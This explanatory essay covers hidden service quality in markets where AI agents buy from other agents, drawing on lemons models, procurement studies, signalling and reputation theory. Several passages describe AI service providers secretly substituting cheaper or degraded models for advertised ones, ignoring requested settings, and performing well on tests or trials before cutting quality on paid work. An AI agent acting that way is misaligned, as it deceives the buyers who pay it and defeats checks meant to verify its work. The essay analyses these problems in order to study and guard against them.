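# Hidden service quality in markets where AI agents buy on price

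## What a buyer of AI services can and cannot see

In some markets, buyers can see what a service costs but not how well the provider will do the work. This problem, called hidden service quality, has always affected patients, car owners and clients of lawyers. It now also affects AI agents (programs built around a language model that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision), because they have begun to pay other agents, and the companies that host models, for parts of their work. Here, "buyer" means the person, firm or agent that pays, and "provider" means the firm or agent that sells.

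Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, describes a planning agent that is assembling a contract review on a budget. It needs a summary of the indemnification clauses, which settle who covers whose losses, and gives that part of the job to an agent in a registry that advertises this skill. A few seconds later the agent returns a well-organised summary, and the planner puts it into the final document. The summary is wrong because the provider runs a small, cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but does not reliably track which party indemnifies which. The planner gets no error message, timeout or malformed reply. Mittal made the case up, so it is not evidence of how often this happens, but nothing in the software that agents use today would prevent it.

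### What can differ behind one price

Suppose the planner had found two agents in the registry, each offering the summary for two cents. The most obvious difference between them would be the model. Providers bill text by the token, a word fragment. According to OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models hosted by dozens of other firms, a leading model often costs 10 to 50 times as much per token as a capable open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. A provider that charges for the leading model but runs the open-weight one keeps the difference.

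Two providers can also run the same model at different levels of compression. Quantization compresses a model by storing its internal numbers with fewer bits, so a 4-bit copy needs about a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one. As OpenRouter points out, the buyer of a quantized copy still gets a response, but the buyer cannot tell from its logs why that response differs from what the full copy would have produced. OpenRouter also found that some heavily quantized copies matched full-precision ones in its own benchmarks. A buyer who discovers the compression level therefore learns more about the provider's costs than about the quality of the work.

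Many models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, and fewer steps cost the provider less. A buyer can request more reasoning effort through a setting, but the provider may not apply it. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes default rules that let a request go to a provider that does not support all the request's settings, and that provider ignores the ones it does not recognize. Buyers can change the default to require full support.

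The work around the model varies as well. One summarising agent might look up terms defined elsewhere in the contract and then check each sentence of its draft against the clause, while another might do neither, but the buyer receives a page of prose from both. What the planner's owner learns about an agent in March may also be false by April, because a provider can swap the model without changing the advertisement. Answering with a different or degraded model while charging for the advertised one is called model substitution, and auditors have found it in commercial services.

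### Hidden types, hidden choices and goods that nobody can check

Economists call it an information asymmetry when one side of a trade knows something relevant that the other does not. The term mostly fits the contract case. The operator of the summarising agent knows which model it runs, but may not know how often that model confuses the parties to an indemnity, and Mittal notes that language models are poor judges of their own competence. Buyer and provider can be equally ignorant of the error rate. A rule that made providers disclose everything they know would reveal the model, but the error rate would remain unknown until somebody ran tests.

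Buyers face two kinds of asymmetry. Adverse selection concerns hidden differences between providers that exist before the trade. The registry holds careful and careless agents, and buyers who cannot tell them apart end up choosing the worse ones, or the better ones leave and the worse ones remain. Moral hazard concerns a hidden choice that the provider makes after the price is agreed. If the summarising agent had always run the small model, the planner faced adverse selection. If it had a large model available but used the small one for this job because nobody would notice, the planner faced moral hazard. The wrong summary looks the same in both cases. A trial purchase helps against a careless agent, but it does little against one that works well during trials and does worse work afterwards.

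The damage an information asymmetry does depends on when, if ever, the buyer finds out what it bought. The usual classification goes back to the economist Phillip Nelson in 1970. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives petrol as an example of an ordinary good, whose characteristics everyone knows. Clothes are a search good, which the buyer can judge by inspection before paying, and wine is an experience good, which the buyer can judge only by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term credence good for a service whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives repairs as the typical example. A car owner can tell that the car runs again but does not know whether it needed the new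 part.

AI tasks fall across this range. A buyer that orders code and already has tests for it can run them in seconds, which makes the code an experience good, or a search good if the buyer can run the tests before it releases the money. This applies only to behaviour the tests cover, so a security hole that no test checks stays hidden. Tomorrow's weather forecast is an experience good that the buyer can check a day later. The contract summary is a credence good for the planner, because checking it means reading the clauses with the skill needed to write the summary, which is the work the planner paid to avoid.

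The classification depends on the buyer as much as on the task, though. A lawyer with the contract open might catch the reversed parties in a few minutes. A planner with a larger budget could pay for a second reading of one summary in twenty and learn something about the provider over time. So "credence good" mostly means that checking costs too much relative to the price of the job, and almost any check costs too much for a two-cent summary. The question of whether the work was necessary also arises with AI services, because an agent that bills by the token decides how many tokens to use, much as a mechanic decides which parts to replace.

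### How agents find and call each other

The planner could have reached its provider through either of two open standards. The older, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects a language model to tools, which are functions on a server such as a database query or a weather lookup. Developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). In the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the buyer's software first requests a server's list of tools, which includes a description of each. The language model uses the descriptions to choose a tool. The software then sends the tool's name and inputs to the server, which returns a result.

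Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 and which reached version 1.0 in March 2026, covers delegation. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that an agent uses MCP to work with a tool and A2A to hand work to another agent. The provider publishes an agent card, a machine-readable file at a fixed address on its website, and buyers can also get cards from registries. The buyer reads the card, sends a message and gets back either a direct answer or a task number, which it can use to follow the task until it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. By design, the buyer cannot see the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan. The planner's faulty summary would have arrived marked as completed, because the provider sets that status and it means only that the work has ended.

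### What a tool description or agent card contains

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists every field in an A2A card. The following comparison shows how those fields differ from an MCP tool definition.

| What a buyer might want to know | MCP tool definition | A2A agent card |
|---|---|---|
| What the service does | Name and description, in free text | Description and a list of skills, in free text |
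| How to call it | Input format | Addresses, accepted formats, login requirements |
| What the result looks like | Output format (optional) | Output formats |
| Who provides it | No field | Organisation and website (optional), signature (optional) |
| Version of the service | No field | Version label |
| Model behind it | No field | No field |
| How often it is right | No field | No field |
| Evidence, and date of testing | No field | No field |
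| Price | No field | No field |

Mittal reached much the same result in June 2026, finding that neither standard had a field for reliability, the conditions under which it falls, evidence or an expiry date. The MCP release of July 2026 did not change that. Mittal sketches a fuller entry, which would state that a service is correct about 91% of the time on a named benchmark of stated size and date, and less accurate on texts longer than roughly 8,000 tokens. The entry would also name the model version and expire after thirty days.

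Some fields in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) give buyers information about a service but do not show its quality. An output format lets the buyer's software check the structure of a result. In the specification's example, a weather tool must return a temperature, a description of conditions and a humidity figure, but a wrong temperature would still pass the check. Tools can also carry annotations about their behaviour, for instance that a tool only reads data, but buyers must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server can notify buyers when its list of tools changes, but replacing the model behind a tool does not change the list and so does not trigger this notification.

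On the A2A side, a buyer can use a signature to check who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. This helps against impostors but doesn't show whether the issuer is good at contracts. The version label could in principle alert a buyer to a new model, but nothing ties the label to the model. A buying agent decides whether to send work at all from the card's list of skills and sample requests, which Ghumare considers closer to product copy than to documentation. Google Cloud describes skills as things the agent is "likely to succeed at", without giving a number.

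The gap is due more to a lack of convention than to technical limits. A2A cards can declare extensions with their own parameters, so a group of providers could already use them to publish error rates. It is harder to say whether buyers should believe those rates.

### Why agents fall back on price

Neither standard contains a price, so the price has to come from a payment system or a marketplace, where it is compulsory. x402 is a payment standard that works over ordinary web requests, MCP and A2A. A provider answers an unpaid request with a notice of its terms, the buyer sends back a signed authorisation, and the provider checks it and collects the money. The notice must state an amount, but a description of the service is optional. The only other required number about the offer is a time limit for completing the payment, which is unrelated to the work.

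An agent comparing two such offers can rank them by price with one line of code. To rank them by quality, it would have to compare two paragraphs of free text, and a careless provider can copy a careful one's paragraph word for word. Asking each agent how good it is does not help much, since the answers are unreliable and every provider has a reason to overstate its quality. Testing works better, but a good test can easily cost more than a small job, and its result is no longer valid once the provider changes the model. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) adds that an agent's abilities change with updates and context, and that there is no common scale for comparing agents that are built differently.

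The sample code for buyers in x402's *Bazaar (Discovery Layer)*, a catalogue of payable services, fetches the listings, keeps those under ten cents and calls the first one left. This is a demonstration for programmers and is weak evidence of how deployed agents choose, but it does show that price is the easiest comparison to write. OpenRouter applies a price rule to real traffic. For ordinary requests, it sets aside providers with recent outages and picks among the cheapest of the rest with a probability proportional to 1/p², where p is the price. With three stable providers at $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens, the first would get about 73% of requests, the second 18% and the third 8%. A provider that halves its price quadruples its weight. Buyers can instead sort by price, speed or delay, but the company says OpenRouter has no quality score to sort or filter by. They can exclude a provider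 they distrust, but they have to discover the problem first.

A buyer can't work out the cost of a summary from the rate per token alone, because it also depends on how many tokens the model uses. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make searching and contracting cheaper but also to introduce frictions such as price obfuscation. A high price isn't a reliable sign of quality either. OpenRouter shows input prices for a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from $0.10 to over $1.00 per million tokens, and found that low-precision copies sometimes perform just as well.

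A buyer that sees only price is a limiting case, the one theory handles most cleanly, but real buyers usually have more information. When a request involves tools, OpenRouter first sorts providers into tiers by how well they have handled tool calls and applies price only within a tier. Coinbase's *x402 Bazaar (Discovery Layer)* ranks search results by a combination of relevance, the number of distinct buyers and payments over the past 30 days, how recently anyone used the service, and how complete its description is. Circle's *Agent Marketplace* drops services that stop responding. People who choose a model for their agents often look at public benchmark scores.

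Some of these signals are much more informative than others. Tool-call records give direct evidence of whether a provider does a certain kind of work properly. Counts of buyers and payments measure popularity, which is weak evidence of quality for a credence good, because a customer who never learns that a summary was wrong has no reason to stop buying. Yang and colleagues propose an auction in which each bid includes a success rate and a cost. In their example of planning a business trip to Beijing, the success rates are between 85% and 95%. Such a figure would have helped the planner with its indemnification clauses only if someone had checked the provider's earlier summaries against the contracts.

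## Models of how hidden quality drives out better providers

Careful work usually costs a provider more than careless work. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, careful providers may earn too little to stay in the market or to keep being careful. Economists have several models of how this happens, which differ mainly in what buyers do with the little they know. A buying agent that infers quality from the market can get a very different result from one that takes the lowest price.

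### The market for used cars

The standard argument comes from George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). In its example, people who buy a new car don't know whether it is good or bad (a "lemon"). After driving it for a while, the owner has a fair idea, but a potential buyer does not, so good and bad used cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, while owners of lemons are happy to sell, so most of the cars on offer are lemons. Akerlof compares this to Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good, but says the comparison is incomplete because both sides can presumably tell good money from bad, whereas only the seller knows the quality of the car.

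Sellers also have little reason to offer better cars. Buyers judge each car by the average quality of the cars on sale, so a seller who offers a better one raises the average slightly for everyone and keeps almost none of the gain.

With many grades of quality, the market can disappear. In Akerlof's example, the quality x of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. Owners know x, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on offer. At a price p, owners offer the cars whose quality is below p, and these have an average quality of p/2. Such a car is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, which is less than the price. This is true at every price, so nobody buys a car.

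The average quality of all the cars is 1, so buyers might start by offering 1.50. Owners of cars with quality above 1.50 hold them back, and the average of the rest is 0.75, which makes them worth 1.125 to buyers. At that price more owners drop out, buyers will pay only about 0.84, and the price keeps falling by a quarter each round.

If buyers and sellers could both see quality, and buyers had enough money, all the cars would sell, for an average gain of half a unit per car. Akerlof uses this to measure the cost of dishonesty, which includes both the money cheated buyers lose and the honest trade that never takes place.

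In this example, the market collapses completely only because buyers value quality at less than twice what owners do. If a car were worth 2.5x to a buyer instead of 1.5x, the cars on offer at price p would be worth an average of 1.25p to buyers, who would gladly pay p. Akerlof claimed only that a complete collapse was quite possible. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which gave him a share of that year's economics prize, judged the article to be probably the most important single contribution to its field.

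### Three ways to buy from good and weak providers

An example with two kinds of provider is closer to the choice a buying agent faces. Suppose a correct result is worth 100 to the buyer and a wrong one is worth nothing. Good providers succeed 92% of the time and spend 70 per job, while weak providers succeed 55% of the time and spend 40. The success rates come from a simulation by Mittal, and the costs are convenient numbers. A good provider's job is worth 92 on average, which is 22 more than it costs, compared with a gain of 15 for a weak provider. A buyer who could see quality would hire a good provider.

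Now suppose that buyers can't see quality but know the share s of good providers in the market. An average job is worth 92s + 55(1 − s) = 55 + 37s, and buyers will pay no more than that. Good providers need at least 70, so they stay only if s is at least about 0.41. If half the providers are good, buyers pay up to 73.50. A good provider then makes at most 3.50 per job, while a weak one makes up to 33.50.

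If only 40% of providers are good, buyers pay at most 69.80 and good providers lose money on every job. Once the good providers leave, buyers pay at most 55, which still leaves weak providers a profit. This market survives, unlike the car market, but a very small change in the mix of providers lowers the success rate from about 70% to 55%.

The outcome is different when the buyer takes the lowest price, because a weak provider can win by asking slightly less than 70, which no good provider can match without losing money. This holds even if 99 in 100 providers are good, as long as the remaining one can handle all the work. A weak agent might be able to, though a single weak plumber could not serve a whole city. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* that an agent can do many jobs at the same time because its owner can copy it,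 with computing cost as the main limit.

How much the buyer loses depends on how many weak providers compete. Several of them would push the price down towards 40, and the buyer would gain 15 per job instead of the 22 it could have gained. A single weak provider could charge 69 for work worth 55, and the buyer would be better off buying nothing. A buyer that considered providers' costs would see that any offer below 70 must come from a weak provider, but one that only sorts offers by price does not use this information.

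Buyers may also face equal prices, for example because a platform sets one fee for a type of job. A buyer that picks at random then gets a good provider with probability s. At a fee of 80, both good and weak providers make money, so neither kind has a reason to leave the market. But a good provider makes 10 per job and a weak one makes 40, so a good provider that can secretly switch to the cheaper method gains 30 per job.

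The table compares the success rates that buyers get under these rules, assuming that providers do not change type.

| How buyers choose | What good providers need in order to stay | Success rate if 90% of providers are good | Success rate if 30% are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with a fixed price of 80 | A fixed price of at least 70 | 88% | 66% |
| Pay up to the value of an average job | A share of at least 0.41 | 88% | 55% |
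| Take the lowest price | Nothing is enough | 55% | 55% |

Real purchasing rules can fall between these. OpenRouter's 1/p² rule would send about 75% of requests to a weak provider charging 40 and 25% to a good one charging 70. The good provider would keep some customers, but the buyer's success rate would be only about 64%.

### Why free claims do not separate good from weak

Good providers could respond by advertising that they are good. Mittal models what happens when they do. Each provider is one of two types, with success rates r_L and r_H, and a fraction λ are the better type. Each provider knows its type and publishes an advertisement, which buyers read to form a belief ρ about how often the provider succeeds. The provider then earns B(ρ), which represents a higher fee, more work or both. Mittal assumes that B rises with ρ, that any provider can publish any advertisement for free, that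 nobody can verify it, and that buyers draw correct conclusions from what they see.

In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing their behaviour. The equilibrium is separating if buyers can tell good providers from bad ones by how they behave, and pooling if they can't. Mittal's first theorem rules out the separating kind. Suppose buyers expected a 92% success rate from providers using one advertisement and 55% from those using another. Providers using the less trusted advertisement would switch, because switching is free and buyers, who can't see who is behind an advertisement, would then pay them more. All providers therefore end up with the same perceived success rate, the average λr_H + (1 − λ)r_L, which is 73.5% if half of them are good. A provider that promises 91% accuracy on its agent card without evidence gains nothing over one that just lists the skill.

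Mittal then lets providers choose their quality. Before the market opens, each can pay an amount κ to become the better type. Buyers will assume each provider is of average quality whether or not it pays, and no provider is large enough to affect that average. Paying therefore earns a provider nothing, so nobody pays and every provider is the weak type. In the example above, doing the job well costs 30 more and is worth 37 more to the buyer, so the improvement would be worth making, but the provider would bear the full cost and receive none of the benefit.

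This conclusion holds for any κ above zero, however small, but it assumes that a provider's income depends only on how buyers perceive it, not on how well it performs. That assumption fits a credence good bought once. If even a few customers notice good work and come back, the provider has some reason to invest, and the collapse is no longer certain.

Good providers can also leave, as in the car market. Mittal gives each type an alternative use of its time, worth u_H to good providers and u_L to weak ones, where u_H ≥ u_L. Everyone stays if B at the average success rate is at least u_H. Otherwise the good providers leave, buyers see the rest as weak, and trade continues only if B(r_L) is at least u_L. If B(ρ) = 100ρ and the earlier costs of 70 and 40 are used for u_H and u_L, the model gives the same 0.41 threshold as before.

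The model has two versions of how a market goes bad. In the exit version, each provider's quality is fixed, and a market with plenty of good providers can carry on indefinitely. Starting with plenty of good providers gives no protection in the investment version, where providers choose their quality. Mittal describes the bad market as the only stable outcome of unverified advertising, which follows from the investment version but not the exit version. The investment version is probably more realistic for AI services, because a provider can replace its model in an afternoon.

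Mittal also ran a simulation in which providers repeatedly chose whether to invest and what to advertise, in response to the previous round. Half had invested at the start. With unverified advertising, the share who invested fell almost to zero within a few rounds, and the success rate fell to 55%. The simulation illustrates the theorem but does not measure a real system. It did not use a language model, and Mittal set both success rates by hand. As a remedy, Mittal proposes a test that weak providers would find too expensive to pass.

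### Auctions decided by price

Economists have studied what happens when governments and companies buy on price and the contract can't specify quality. In Manelli and Vincent (1995), *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, sellers know their own quality and the buyer does not. Better quality costs more to supply, so the sellers who can bid lowest have the worst product. Manelli and Vincent concluded that auctions are frequently inefficient for such purchases, and that the buyer often does better by making sellers take-it-or-leave-it offers one at a time. In their 1992 working paper of the same title, the auction is the best method in only a small class of cases.

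*Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2025) shows that no procurement rules can make a better seller more likely to win than a worse one. It uses essentially the same model, in which a product of quality q costs the seller q and is worth v(q) to the buyer. Under any rules, a low-quality seller can bid as a high-quality one would, and it has lower costs if it wins. The buyer can at most give them equal chances.

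For example, suppose qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the buyer values quality at three times its cost, so that v(q) = 3q. The lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. With two bidders, the winner's quality is 1/3 on average, which is worth 1 to the buyer. The price is 2/3 on average, so the buyer gains 1/3. With n bidders the gain is 1/(n + 1), so it shrinks with each extra bidder and is 0.09 with ten. If the buyer instead picks one seller at random and offers a price of 1, which every seller accepts, it gets average quality of 1/2, worth 1.50, and gains 0.50.

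The result reverses when quality matters less. In this example, the auction is the best method if even the worst product is quite valuable and extra quality is worth less than twice what it costs.

For cases in between, the buyer can restrict the bids. A seller in Zhang's scheme may bid only within certain ranges, and anyone who would have bid in a gap must move up to the next permitted bid. Tied sellers draw lots. The simplest version is a price floor, which Lopomo, Persico and Villa had already shown to be best in some settings. A floor removes the advantage of a very low bid but makes the buyer pay more. In the 92/55 example, a floor of 70 would put all providers in the same lottery and give the buyer an average gain of 37s − 15. Without the floor, weak providers would compete with each other and the buyer would gain about 15. The floor helps only if s is above about 0.81, so it is useful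 mainly where most providers are already good.

### Evidence from public contracts

Decarolis (2013), in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening*, studied what happened when Italian public bodies began awarding building contracts to the lowest bidder. Their earlier auctions automatically excluded bids far below the average, which made the choice of winner close to a lottery. Decarolis compared the city of Turin, which changed its rules in 2003, with similar bodies elsewhere that had to keep the old system. In Turin, the winning bidder's discount grew by about 13% of the maximum price the city would pay, but cost overruns grew by 6% of that maximum and delays by 28% of the planned length of the job. At least half the savings disappeared in later renegotiation.

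The county of Turin made the same change two months later, but its overruns and delays rose only about a third as much as the city's, and the rise was not statistically significant. The county spent more time checking whether low bids were realistic. This suggests that checking can prevent most of the damage, but Decarolis found that it also cut the initial savings by a third and delayed the award of contracts.

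These results leave open whether worse firms were winning or the same firms were working less carefully. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026) studied this question in American defence contracts in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*. Officials must advertise contracts publicly if they expect the value to exceed $25,000, so the researchers compared contracts around that limit. Advertising brought in about 60% more bids and lowered prices by 6%. It also raised the probability of cost overruns by 7% and of delays by 8%, mainly for services and complex contracts. Most of the effect came from different firms winning rather than from firms changing their behaviour, which fits adverse selection.

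Carril and colleagues estimated that the cheapest policy is to advertise nearly all contracts for fully specified products and few of the complex ones. Open registries of agents resemble advertised contracts because anyone can offer a service. By analogy, price competition should do little harm when an agent buys code that must pass a complete set of tests, and more when it buys a summary of a contract. The comparison is loose because a builder can demand more money halfway through a job, while a provider of two-cent summaries cannot, so any loss to the buyer would have to come from worse summaries.

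The evidence is mixed. Carril and colleagues discuss an Italian study by Coviello and Mariniello, which found that publicly advertising contracts lowered prices without increasing delays. Most of those contracts went through auctions that excluded very low bids, and there were already about 36 bidders on average, so a few more bidders may have made little difference.

A buyer can also stop deciding on price alone. Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023), in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, followed a buyer that began to rate its suppliers and count past performance alongside price. The share of audited items that met safety and quality standards rose from 25% to 90%, at almost no extra cost to the buyer. The effect was much larger than any in the Turin or defence studies, and it came from a buyer that could audit the work.

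Some governments have drawn similar conclusions. China buys many generic drugs through national tenders in which price is the main criterion. Stanford Law School's *Drug Centralized Procurement in China* (2025) reports average price cuts of about 50% over the first nine rounds and more than 70% in the tenth, along with concerns about the drugs' quality. The eleventh round dropped the lowest price as a key measure and banned bids below cost, according to Yicai Global's *Over 400 Firms Bid in China's 11th Batch of Centralized Drug Procurement*. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed that quality should normally count for at least 30% of the decision in public contracts (*Commission proposes simpler and more strategic Public Procurement rules*). These decisions show that large buyers worry about buying on price alone, but they do not measure the harm.

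### When good providers stay

Many markets with hidden quality work reasonably well, including the used-car market, which was the original example. Studies of used-car markets have mostly found weak adverse selection or none, although inspection records from the Swiss canton of Basel-City show that owners sold a disproportionate share of below-average cars. People also buy used cars online without seeing them in person. Lewis (2009) argues that this is possible partly because sellers publish photographs and detailed descriptions, which commit them to delivering the car shown. Text on an agent card commits a provider in this way only if somebody can compare it with the work and hold the provider to it.

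Whether good providers stay also depends on their costs. In the two-type example, where good work costs 70, they stay if their share is at least (70 − 55)/(92 − 55), or about 0.41. If good work cost 60, a share of about 0.14 would be enough. If it cost 55 or less, good providers would stay at any share, because even a market full of weak providers would support a price that covered the cost of good work.

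The value of the task has a similar effect. If a correct result is worth 1,000 and the costs are still 70 and 40, weak work is worth 550. That is far more than it costs to do the job well, so buyers who infer average quality will pay enough to keep good providers in the market. The share at which a price floor of 70 would help buyers also falls, from 0.81 to about 0.08. Many tasks that people give to agents are probably like this, with a few cents of computing producing an answer worth several dollars, so the form of exit that Akerlof described should be uncommon there. But good providers still lose the sale if the buying agent ranks offers by price, because the weak provider is still cheaper by 30.

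Buyers who can check results before paying also protect good providers, since they will pay up to 92 for good work whatever the average is. Levin (2001), in *Information and the Market for Lemons*, proved that making sellers' private information public improves trade whenever demand falls as the price rises. If only some buyers are informed, however, the others may not benefit. In the model in *Buyer Information and Adverse Selection*, informed buyers take more of the high-quality goods and leave the others with a worse selection. An agent that cannot test what it buys might therefore do worse in a market where competing buyers can.

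Finally, providers may not know how good they are. Akerlof noted that if buyers and sellers make the same estimates of each car's quality, trade goes ahead much as it would with full information. In the car example, owners who knew only the average quality would value their cars at 1 and buyers would value them at 1.50, so all the cars could sell. The effect is harder to predict when sellers are partly informed. Levin showed that better-informed sellers make buyers more suspicious, which lowers demand, but may also change which sellers are willing to trade, so total trade can rise or fall.

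Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar assume in their model of AI labour markets that agents are unsure of their own ability and have to pay for experiments to learn about it. In Mittal's formal model each provider knows its type, but the theorem about free claims does not need that assumption, because a provider that doesn't know its quality cannot reveal it either. Whether this ignorance affects which providers leave the market depends on costs. An operator that runs an expensive model knows its costs even if it doesn't know that the model is right 92% of the time, so it will still leave at a price of 69.80. Ignorance keeps good providers in the market only when good and weak work cost about the same, as with two agents that run the same model on different instructions that neither operator has tested.

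## When signals, tests and reputation can reveal quality

A good provider can stay in business if it can show its quality in a way a weak provider will not copy. The provider can pay for evidence, or the buyer can test it, offer it a choice of contracts that reveals its quality, or rely on its record. Each method works only if costs meet certain conditions, because a weak provider will imitate a good one whenever doing so is profitable.

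### Evidence that costs weak providers more

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers can recognise productive applicants before hiring them. In the main example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to an employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but y units of it cost a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip the education if 2 − y* is below 1, and the more productive workers get it if 2 − y*/2 is above 1. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, and employers find that educated workers are more productive, as they expected.

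This works only because education is easier for the better workers to get. If it were equally hard for both groups, both would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

Signalling can also be wasteful. An education requirement of 1.9 sorts workers no better than one of 1.1, but it costs the productive group more. If the groups are the same size, employers with no information would pay everyone 1.50. With the signal, productive workers end up with less than 1.50 after paying for their education, and both groups are worse off than they would be without it. Spence also found stable outcomes in which everyone gets the same education and employers learn nothing from it. Similarly, buyers would learn nothing from a benchmark that every provider spends money to pass.

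### Choices that sort providers

In Spence's model the informed side moves first, whereas in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) the uninformed side does. Insurers can't tell safe customers from accident-prone ones, but they can offer full cover at a high rate and partial cover at a low rate. Accident-prone customers choose full cover, while safe customers accept partial cover to get the low rate, so the choice reveals the risk. Safe customers end up with less cover than they would if insurers could recognise them, because insurers would then sell them full cover at the low rate.

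A single contract for everyone cannot last, because a rival can offer slightly less cover at a better rate and attract only the safe customers. If few customers are accident-prone, the pair of contracts can't last either, because a rival can make money from one contract that both groups prefer. The market then has no equilibrium. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later showed that an equilibrium always exists if insurers and customers can choose what information to disclose.

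A buyer of AI services could offer a similar choice. In the earlier example, good providers succeed 92% of the time at a cost of 70 per job, and weak ones succeed 55% of the time at a cost of 40. Suppose the buyer lets each provider choose between 43 whatever the result, and 77 for a correct result but nothing for a wrong one. Good providers would lose money on the first offer, but they expect 70.84 from the second. Weak providers expect only 42.35 from the second offer, so they take the 43.

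The buyer has to honour both offers for this to work. If it hired only providers that chose the second one, weak providers would choose it too, because 42.35 still covers their costs. The buyer also has to find out which results were wrong, and that is difficult with a credence good such as a contract summary.

### What a test must cost

Mittal's first theorem shows that buyers learn nothing from free claims. The second adds a credential, such as a passed test, which costs a good provider c_H and a weak one c_H + c. Let G be the extra income a provider gets when buyers believe it is good. A good provider will pay for the credential if c_H ≤ G, and a weak one will not if c_H + c > G. Mittal proves that a separating equilibrium, in which only good providers get the credential, exists exactly when both conditions hold.

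If buyers pay what they expect the work to be worth, G is 37 in the 92/55 example. A test that costs good providers 10 and weak ones 40 would separate them. But it would not give a weak provider a reason to improve, because good work costs 30 more per job and the test adds 10, for a total of 40 against a gain of 37. To make improving worthwhile, the test could cost a good provider at most 7. In Mittal's simulation, as c rose past G, the share of providers making false claims fell from a majority to almost none, and the success rate rose from about 65% to 92%.

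Mittal proposes several ways to create such a test. The benchmark details in a fuller registry entry would help, because evidence that others can reproduce is harder to fake than a bare error rate. Buyers could also send known-answer tasks, jobs whose correct results they already have. A weak provider has a 55% chance of passing a single task, but if the buyer sends ten and requires eight correct answers, about 96% of good providers pass and about 10% of weak ones do. Ten trial jobs are expensive for a buyer that needs one two-cent summary, so Mittal also proposes attestations, in which an independent party tests a provider once and signs a statement that many buyers can use.

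A provider could still pass the test with a good model and then do the paid work with a cheap one. c is close to zero for that provider because it has the ability the test measures. Buyers would have to keep testing it with tasks that look like ordinary jobs.

### Who checks the attester

An obvious objection to attestations is that buyers now have to trust the attester, which the provider may have paid. Mittal takes this seriously and points out that attackers have compromised certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. The reply has three parts:

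- Attesters should publish a signed transcript of a public benchmark in a permanent log, so that anyone can rerun the test and expose invented results.
- Buyers who trust no attester can still run their own tests. A corrupt attester makes buying slower and more expensive but does not prevent it.
- Attesters can put down a deposit that they lose if a rerun shows inflated scores, and buyers can stop trusting those whose predictions turn out too high.

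Providers can prepare for a public benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues note that benchmark scores are often only weakly linked to real-world performance. Mittal concedes that buyers could not detect a biased choice of tests from a log, and that collusion is profitable until buyers have seen enough results of their own. Comparing predictions with results also requires buyers to recognise a wrong result. Attestation is therefore most convincing for work that buyers could check themselves at some expense, such as code, where it saves each of them from repeating the same tests.

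### Reputation needs a profit margin

A provider that passes a test and then lowers its quality may still worry about losing customers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when that worry is enough to prevent cheating. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality, and that all customers leave a firm as soon as it cheats one of them. Even then, firms always cheat if the price only just covers the cost of good work, because they lose no profit when the customers leave. To prevent this, buyers have to pay a premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money". Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, added that the premium also repays firms for what they spent building a reputation.

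A short calculation gives the size of the premium. Suppose an honest provider makes a profit of m in each period and could make g more by cheating. The buyer detects cheating with probability x and then never comes back. The discount factor d is what one unit of next period's income is worth today. Honest business is worth m + dm + d²m + …, which adds up to m/(1 − d). Cheating once brings in g now but carries a probability x of losing all business from the next period on, an expected loss of dx × m/(1 − d). Honesty pays if this loss is at least g, which means that

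m ≥ g(1 − d)/(dx).

In the example g is 30, the difference between the cost of good and weak work. The table shows the margin a provider needs.

| Probability that the buyer detects cheating | Margin needed if d = 0.95 | Margin needed if d = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 16 | 0.30 |
| 2% | 79 | 1.50 |

With d at 0.95 and a 10% chance of detection, an honest provider has to charge about 86. Good work is worth 92 to the buyer, but a buyer that could gain 15 by buying weak work for 40 would pay at most 77 for good work. That price would leave good providers a margin of 7, which is enough to keep them honest only if buyers detect at least 23% of cheating. With a 2% chance of detection, the price would have to be 149, more than the work is worth. Buyers would pay 149 if a correct result were worth 1,000 instead of 100.

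The last column shows how much frequent trade helps. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), an earlier version of the theory, treats rare purchases, slow discovery and hard-to-detect faults as equivalent to a higher interest rate. Agents that trade hundreds of times a day could have a d very close to 1 for each job. But d also reflects the chance that the provider leaves the market or the buyer no longer needs the service, and if faults take weeks to discover, a provider can cheat on many jobs before buyers notice.

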